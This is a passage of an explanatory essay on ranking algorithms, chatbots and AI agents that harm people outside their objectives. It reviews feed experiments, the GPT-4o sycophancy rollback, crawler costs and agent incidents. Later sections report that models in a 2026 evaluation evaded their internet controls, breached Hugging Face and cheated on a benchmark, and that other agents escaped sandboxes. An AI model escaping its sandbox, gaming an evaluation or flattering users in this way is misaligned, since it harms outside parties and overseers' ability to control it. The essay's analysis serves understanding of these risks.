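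*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X published new ranking weights in August 2026, which cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Social Media Today lists the main new weights, which a Business Insider reporter read from the code.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by private message | 5 |
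| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply is now worth ten likes, as in the example above. On X's scale the calm post would score 0.10 and the provoking one 0.17, compared with 0.185 and 0.425 under the 2023 weights. The new weights narrow the gap, but the provoking post still scores higher. The negative weights could reverse that order. If the user's chance of reporting the provoking post were three in 10,000 higher than for the calm one, the penalty would cancel its lead.

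X's objective therefore counts some kinds of annoyance, but only through things the viewer might do. If a post abuses people outside its audience and the audience enjoys it, hardly anyone will report it, and the abuse won't lower the post's score. Social Media Today reports that the penalties mostly affect what the individual viewer sees and have little effect on the post's wider reach.

These weights are also X's own account of its system, and nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is the code it runs. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version of the code, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision in the finished timeline back to its source. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The 2026 release is much larger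 and includes the weights, but according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X still withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented change to ranking weights came in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and watching. He said this would be better for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on the site.

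Internal documents later showed that Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and shares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop visiting. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied the documents. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported on them in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021).

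Under the new formula, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Further multipliers depended on how closely the people involved were connected. If every reply counted as significant, the provoking post in the example above would score 0.94 and the calm one 0.40.

Publishers quickly noticed the effects of ranking for engagement. Jonah Peretti, who ran the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in autumn 2018 about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the company or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

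Political parties in Europe made a similar complaint to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, so this estimate isn't reliable evidence that the change caused the shift. But the party and BuzzFeed complained independently, and both described an incentive that the new formula would create.

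Facebook's data scientists reached a similar view. One internal memo said the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed removing the part of the formula that rewarded posts likely to set off long chains of reshares. In 2020 Facebook did this for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then reported that Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with the measure of meaningful interactions, which had started as a proxy for users' well-being.

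Facebook's emoji reactions provide a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) that Facebook had counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. Its staff found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active.

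A former employee selected these documents to make a case against the company, and outsiders can't check most of the tests they describe. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before such platforms existed. That is true of the United States, but the 2018 change could still have made the divisions worse.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a more rigorous comparison on Twitter, where users could choose between the ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest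 tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in mixed order, without knowing which feed each came from.

The researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much answers typically varied among the chronological tweets. Tweets in the ranked feed were 0.47 SD angrier. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Partisanship was 0.24 SD higher, as was hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (out-group animosity). After reading the ranked tweets, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the opposing side and 0.08 SD better about their own.

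Users valued the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). But they valued the ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 SD, and those tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

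Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a similar gap in a more recent study of X. The content in users' feeds did not match the personal values they had stated, and the gap grew as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see tweets like it, and kept the top ten. The tweets in this stated-preference feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's.

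Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced partisanship and hostility, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Even a perfect measure of what users want might therefore make them better off while the people they dislike received as much abuse as ever. To protect those people, a platform would have to count the harm to them separately. The researchers tried a simple version of this that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

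The audit is limited because it covered only one point in time and more than half the participants were aged 18 to 34. The stated-preference feed was also drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected, so that pool may have contained few civil tweets by opponents. Readers might also misjudge an author's tone, but labels from the language model GPT-4 broadly matched theirs.

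### Changing the feed for weeks or months

A tweet that briefly makes someone feel worse about the other side may have no lasting effect on their opinions. Four experiments tested for longer effects by changing what people saw during normal use of the platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) was done with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) was done without X's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used the choice of feeds that X already offered. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and broadest trial.

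All four measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | What changed | Participants and length | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed replaced the ranked one on Facebook or Instagram | Over 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram; three months in 2020 | None detected |
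| Piccardi and colleagues | Posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes moved up or down on X | About 1,250; ten days in 2024 | Feelings about the other party shifted by about 2 points |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | 4,965; seven weeks in 2023 | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386; up to six months in 2024–25 | Gap between parties shrank by 1.5 points |

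The Meta experiment greatly changed people's feeds but not their political attitudes. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. It is therefore hard to call either the ranked or the chronological feed the harmful one.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced untrustworthy news in its normal ranked feed. If so, the comparison made the algorithm look better than it usually was, because the control group used a temporarily cleaned-up version. The objection mainly affects the figures for untrustworthy content, and it doesn't show that an ordinary feed would have changed people's attitudes.

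In the Piccardi experiment, a language model identified hostile or anti-democratic political posts, and a browser extension moved them up in some people's feeds and down in others'. People who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The effect is more credible because it went both ways. The Meta experiment replaced the whole ranking system with date order, which changed many things at once. Some of those changes may have offset each other, which could be why it found no such effect.

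Gauthier and colleagues found that the effect of X's ranking depends on which feed people start with. About a quarter of their participants already used the chronological feed. Switching these people to the ranked feed made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching off the ranked feed had no such effects on people who already used it.

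The researchers' explanation is that people who saw conservative activists in the ranked feed began following them and continued to do so afterwards. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who kept their feeds in date order. If this is right, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off, like Meta's, can miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

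The asymmetry might also exist because those who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority who had rejected X's default, and they may react differently to ranking. Only about 1,200 of them completed the final survey, and several of the results only narrowly met the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Because X promoted conservative posts and demoted those by traditional media, it is also unclear from the results whether its engagement objective or some other feature of its system caused the shift in opinion. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarisation changed. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than deeper political identities.

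Stray and colleagues asked other researchers to propose better rankers, had a panel judge the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension ran the rankers on participants' desktop computers before and after the 2024 presidential election. One ranker moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and a second also moved toxic posts down. The third added posts that challenge stereotypes of each party. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were expected to value. The fifth inserted news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

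Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, a tiny change that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point thermometer change with the long-run rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals two and a half years of that rise. It came partly from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

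The most effective rankers were the one that also demoted toxic posts (a reduction of 0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

The new rankers reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. Since an outside team could raise use of X while also reducing hostility, X apparently had not maximized the time its desktop users spent and could have had slightly more use with slightly less hostility. Facebook, similarly, could drop the weight on angry faces without losing activity.

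But users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD on average. The rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of this decline. The one that demoted toxic posts caused no significant decline, yet it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did.

The results call for caution. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect on it was statistically significant only at the loosest threshold in common use. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

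### What people would pay for everyone to leave

Most of these trials measure effects on users, who at least get something from the platform. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues looked for harm to everyone else in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked more than 1,000 American university students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so both products look valuable by the usual measure.

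The researchers then asked the same users what it would be worth to them if other students at their university deactivated their accounts too. On average, users would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Students without an account would have paid more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

People can rationally keep an account on a platform they wish didn't exist. A student who quits TikTok alone misses out, because their friends still talk about it and arrange things on it. If everyone quits at once, there is less to miss. Researchers estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed, even though they were right to keep using it as long as others did.

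The harm that ranking for engagement does to non-users is a negative externality. The usual evidence that a free app benefits people is that they choose to use it and would want to be paid to stop. That evidence leaves out the harm to non-users.

The amounts are less certain than the direction. Students live and socialize close together, so being left out probably matters more to them than to most adults. They also had to put a price on something unfamiliar, a campus where nearly everybody has left the platform. Most importantly for the question of ranking, they were valuing the platform as a whole. A chronological TikTok that all their friends used might make non-users feel just as excluded.

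Some of the possible harms to outsiders are much more serious. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostile posts about refugees surged online, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This link weakened during internet and Facebook outages, which makes it harder to argue that those towns were simply more hostile anyway. But the study doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of everything else Facebook does, including giving hostile people a place to find each other.

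### Did the ranking do it, or did the users?

People choose whom to follow and what to click, and some researchers think these choices explain most of what critics attribute to algorithms. Milli and colleagues summarise later studies of YouTube, which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that recommendations led them there step by step. Milli's participants also made some partisan choices, since the posts they said they preferred still included attacks on their opponents.

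The Twitter audit was designed to address this objection. Its baseline already reflected whom people followed, and the ranking still added anger and hostility. People also said they didn't particularly want the political tweets the ranking chose. These findings rule out the simplest form of the objection, that the ranking just gives people what they would have picked for themselves. The Piccardi experiment also showed that the order of posts can change feelings while people and their follow lists stay the same.

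Ranking also influences whom users choose to follow. In the X experiment, some people followed activists because the ranking had shown them the activists' posts. A researcher who later looked only at the follow lists would count those accounts as the users' own choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline may have the same problem, because years of ranked feeds had influenced whom their participants followed. If so, their audit would understate the total effect of ranking.

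Spillovers could make the underestimate much larger. Suppose the Polish party's estimate is right, and the share of its posts that were negative rose from 50% to 80% after the 2018 change in ranking weights. If an experiment then gives some users a chronological feed, 80% of the party's posts in that feed will still be negative, because the party is still writing for the ranked feed. If the ranked feed raises that share to 85% (a made-up figure), the experiment finds an effect of five percentage points, although the change in weights has added 35.

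Stray and colleagues expect such second-order effects to strengthen the benefits of better ranking, since politicians and journalists would write differently if every feed rewarded constructive posts. This forecast is reasonable, but writers might instead learn to imitate the features that a classifier rewards, as people do with other scores, which would reduce the gain.

The evidence that ranking causes wider political harm is indirect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining rewards for engagement with personalised results increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. Stray and colleagues, however, consider laboratory studies on simulated platforms inconclusive overall. American polarisation was also rising for decades before feeds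 existed, so ranking can be at most one cause among several.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Neither the X experiment nor the alternative rankers detectably changed well-being. Leaving a platform seems to help a little, but nobody has shown that reordering its posts does. All of these experiments studied adults, so they don't show what ranking does to children.

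On present evidence, Twitter's ranking in early 2023 selected angrier and more hostile posts than date order would have, including political posts that readers valued less. There is also good evidence that moving hostile posts up or down changes feelings towards the other party by a point or two, for as long as the trials lasted. The students' answers show that the platforms' existence makes people without accounts worse off, though nobody knows how much of this comes from ranking. Harm to a country's politics through what parties and publishers choose to write is plausible and could be larger than any of these effects, but the experiments so far couldn't have detected it. The same goes for violence against people who never open the app.

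## What changes when the system talks to people or acts for itself?

Ranking algorithms arrange what other people have written. A chatbot writes the replies itself, so its developer can train it to produce whatever users approve of. Users then act on those replies in their dealings with other people. An AI agent can send a message, place an order or change a file on a stranger's computer without going through the user. The people affected have no say in the system's objective, and in one 2026 case the operator took a week to realise whom its agents had harmed.

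### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

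OpenAI trains its chatbots by scoring their replies to prompts with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The training objective is in effect a weighted mix of these signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

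Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals that favour agreement score them 0.4 and 0.9 (made-up figures). If those signals carry 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. Two changes that each add 20% would therefore look safe when tested separately. Together they bring the weight to 40%, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

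Before launch, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update.

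The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used the product. The update had been trained partly on the same clicks, so a model pushed too far toward earning them was almost certain to pass. The testers were the only people in the process judging something else.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook was slower, and kept rewarding angry-face reactions for months after its staff had confirmed the problem. Flattery was also easy to notice because every user could see it. The account of the flattery problem is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check how much each signal contributed.

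### What flattery costs the other person in a quarrel

If a reply persuades a user not to apologise to a sister, the user can rate the reply but the sister can't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this unrecorded harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first checked how often 11 widely used models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case the researchers chose, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That number looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results from three sets of questions. It makes sense only as a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on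 the Reddit posts was zero by design. The tests date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of those models.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared a flattering reply with a disapproving one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much flattery changed their ratings.

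| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own past quarrel, in a live chat of eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 10% less willing to make amends. Neither a warm tone nor labelling a reply as AI-written made a significant difference to these judgements, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to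 mention the other person or their point of view.

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Training on such ratings will produce more flattery, and an operator that measures success by returning users will have no reason to reduce it.

The size of the effect in ordinary use is harder to judge because the experiments had no neutral adviser. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint that, for the live chat, they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The 0.49 is therefore the difference between flattery and condemnation. If a neutral adviser would have landed halfway, flattery alone would account for about a quarter of a point. The researchers tried neutral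 replies, but readers often took them as approval.

The live chat also used ambiguous quarrels from participants' own lives, and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have owed no apology. In those cases, the disapproving chatbot was the misleading one. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that the study covered only brief interactions.

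The direction of the effect is convincing, since it appeared in all three experiments. But the researchers didn't survey the people on the other side of these quarrels. Their loss is inferred from participants becoming less willing to apologize, and it is unknown how many of those apologies would have happened anyway.

### Actions that reach people who never agreed to them

A person who gets bad advice can reconsider before acting on it, but an agent acts without giving anyone that chance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "externality of action" for the harm an agent's actions do to people who had no part in authorising the agent.

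Darapaneni and colleagues describe a manufacturer that lets an agent reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. Misleading text on one supplier's web page causes the agent to ignore a rival's quotes. It then buys at 20% above the market price, forty times, before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the manufacturer overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. This is a private loss because the manufacturer chose to use the agent, although Darapaneni and colleagues count it among the externalities. The rival is an outsider that may have lost forty orders through an arrangement it knew nothing about. If the supplies were safety equipment, the workers who depended on them could be worse off too.

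A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order before somebody asked about the price. The agent repeated its mistake until the review. Darapaneni and colleagues put this into a formula for the cost of each action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that no human reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how fast errors spread when other actions also go unreviewed. When h is smaller than c, the value of a that minimizes total cost is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 1.

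The formula doesn't specify whose harm h includes, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose a review costs 10, β is 1.5, and an unreviewed action has an expected harm of 3 to the operator and 5 to outsiders.

| Harm the operator counts | Actions reviewed | Operator's cost per action | Outsiders' cost per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 22% | 7.3 | 8.4 | 15.7 |
| Everyone's | 92% | 9.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 |

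The operator saves about 2 per action by counting only its own losses, and outsiders lose about 8. Like the navigation app that gives residents' time a weight of zero, the operator leaves other people's losses out of its calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the formula as their own synthesis and say that nobody has estimated its parameters for a real deployment. The formula supports the claim that operators will review too little, but can't show by how much.

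### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

The clearest real case so far involves Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems.

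According to Fortune (2026), the models searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said that the models were acting only to solve the evaluation. Their score measured success at the exercise and did not account for the effects on the owner of the systems they entered.

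OpenAI had a chance to prevent the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour that led to it had emerged in the company's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Training produced the behaviour, but continuing the tests after the warnings was a management decision. The company later paused some of its training. The agents also reached other organisations' systems.

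Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported similar incidents. The Decoder cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as saying that Anthropic's agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

We can't estimate how often agents cause accidents from these cases without knowing how many runs the companies carried out. The Hugging Face case comes from a laboratory that was testing unusually capable models on hacking tasks, so it may be a poor guide to how an agent that books flights would behave. Outsiders also hear only about incidents that somebody looked for and published.

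### Tracing an agent to its owner

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it without knowing whose agents were responsible. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably done it and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

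*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to trace an agent to the account that runs it. The organisation under attack sees the traffic and the damage, but can't identify the account from them. The company that hosts the model logs every request and the account that sent it, but can't tell which session caused a particular problem elsewhere. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both hosted the model and operated the agents, and tracing them still took a week.

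The researchers also give more ordinary examples. A company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work, then escalates to harassment. Another agent checks prices so often that it overwhelms the service it is checking. The operators meant no harm, and the victims have no direct way to ask the person responsible to stop.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for instance an unusual reference number in a support message. The model's host then searches its logs for that phrase within a short period and finds the account running the agent. They report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. For operators who are, they have a version that matches the meaning of a message instead of its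 exact words. The method requires an honest host and an agent that is still reading things the authorised body can change. It doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers are also hard to trace. Investigators do identify them by combining records from several organisations, but Chocron and colleagues argue that this is too slow when one operator can run many agents at once. That seems plausible, but their evidence is forecasts of how many firms will adopt agents and a comparison with the backlog of reported software flaws, not a count of untraceable agent incidents.

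### Crawlers and machine-written bug reports

Companies routinely collect text and images for training with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, and the websites pay for the bandwidth. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth it used to serve images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to crawlers collecting material for AI models.

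Bots made about 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia can serve popular pages cheaply from copies in data centres near its readers, but bots also request obscure pages that must come from its main data centres. By those figures, a bot's page view produced about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The bots include search engines and other older programs, so AI companies aren't responsible for all of the 65%.

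Smaller hosts are less able to absorb this. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month and cost it more than $5,000. In a March 2025 post titled *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working time each week fending off crawlers. He said the crawlers came from tens of thousands of addresses and were disguised as ordinary visitors, which made it hard to block them or learn who had sent them.

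Low-quality AI-written reports take time from people who maintain free software. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and the project paid rewards to people who found security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were low-quality AI output, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. At the low end of those ranges, the team spent more than 28 person-hours on false reports for every real one.

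AI can't account for all 28 hours, because most of the invalid reports weren't obviously machine-written, and bad reports existed long before chatbots. But Stenberg said the share of valid reports had fallen sharply from earlier years. When software can write a convincing report in seconds, a person hoping for a reward has little to lose by sending one, and the maintainers still have to check it. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

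AI tools have also helped the project. In autumn 2025 a researcher who used them sent curl a long list of suspected faults, which led to about 50 fixes. By spring 2026 Stenberg said that much of the rubbish had given way to a flood of reports, many of them good, that took him hours a day. Better software therefore reduced the false reports, but the maintainers still had to do the work of handling the rest. Every real fix benefits outsiders who use curl, but the sender still decides how much of the maintainers' time to use.

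### An old problem with some new features

The first section separated errors from externalities by asking whether a perfect version of the product would still do harm. For the systems in this section, the answer varies. A flawless crawler would still raise Wikimedia's bills, and a chatbot that flattered perfectly would please its users even more. Both harms are externalities, because the score leaves out the people who bear them. A flawless agent in OpenAI's test would have solved the exercise without leaving its test environment. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, which also damaged the company's own systems, and in that way it resembles the faulty map that sent cars across James Campbell's lawn. But obedience alone would not protect outsiders, because the agent that harasses customers is doing what its operator asked.

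Harm to large numbers of people isn't new either, as Robodebt showed. Its victims at least received a letter and could dispute the debt, however unfairly the scheme treated them. Hugging Face received no notice, and the attack was over before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

An agent's wider reach is a bigger change. A navigation company could in principle list every street its app might use and give each one a weight in the objective. An agent with internet access can affect any system it can reach, so its operator can't measure the harm to each outsider in advance. That makes it much harder to include the harm in the objective, and strengthens the case for limiting where the agent can act.

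It has also become harder to tell which company is responsible, though this matters less than it first appears. DeVault often can't tell whose crawlers he is blocking. The mayors of Leonia and Piscataway always knew which companies were sending the traffic, but knowing didn't get the cars off their streets.

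## Why do organisations keep running a system that harms outsiders?

Some operators know that their systems harm outsiders. New Jersey officials, for example, told the navigation companies about the traffic on local side streets, without result. Nokhiz and colleagues name three kinds of bad practice, which go back to a 1936 article by the sociologist Robert Merton. Ignorance is incomplete knowledge of a system or of how its parts interact. Error is reasoning from a wrong assumption or out-of-date information. "Immediacy of interests" is a preference for the short term.

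They acknowledge that the labels depend on context, so the same case can fit different labels depending on the organisation's priorities. None of the three labels quite fits an operator that understands the harm but continues because stopping would cost it money.

### Tests that miss the harm

Before changing a ranking system, an operator usually runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. This is a good way to measure how the change affects those users, but it can be useless for measuring what they then do to others.

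Suppose each user of a social media service receives 10 hostile replies a week. A new ranking system provokes people, so everyone who has it sends one more hostile reply a week, to anyone on the service. The operator tests it on 5% of its million users. Those 50,000 people send 50,000 extra replies a week, spread evenly across all million users, so each user receives an average of 0.05 more.

| Share of users with the new ranking | Hostile replies received by users who have it | Hostile replies received by users who don't | Difference the test measures |
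|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.05 | 10.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 11 | nobody left to compare | none |

The test finds no effect, the operator launches the new ranking, and hostile replies rise by 10%. A bigger test would still find no effect, only with more precision. Comparing the test week with the week before wouldn't help much either, because a rise of half a percent would probably be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

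In this example the operator could find the problem by counting replies sent, because users with the new ranking send one more than the others. But the operator would have to suspect the problem before choosing that measure. Other test designs can detect spillovers (effects on people who didn't receive the new version), but they take more effort than the standard design.

The standard test can also hide the operator's own losses. If hostile replies drive people off the service, users with and without the new ranking leave at the same rate, so the test doesn't detect the loss. It does detect any extra time people spend because of the new ranking, since only one group has that ranking, and this biases the decision towards launching.

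A test that lasts two weeks also misses harms that grow slowly. If a feedback loop makes a harm 2% worse every week, the harm will be 4% worse when the test ends and 180% worse after a year. Margins at the German petrol stations did not rise until about a year after both competitors had adopted pricing software, so a short test would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

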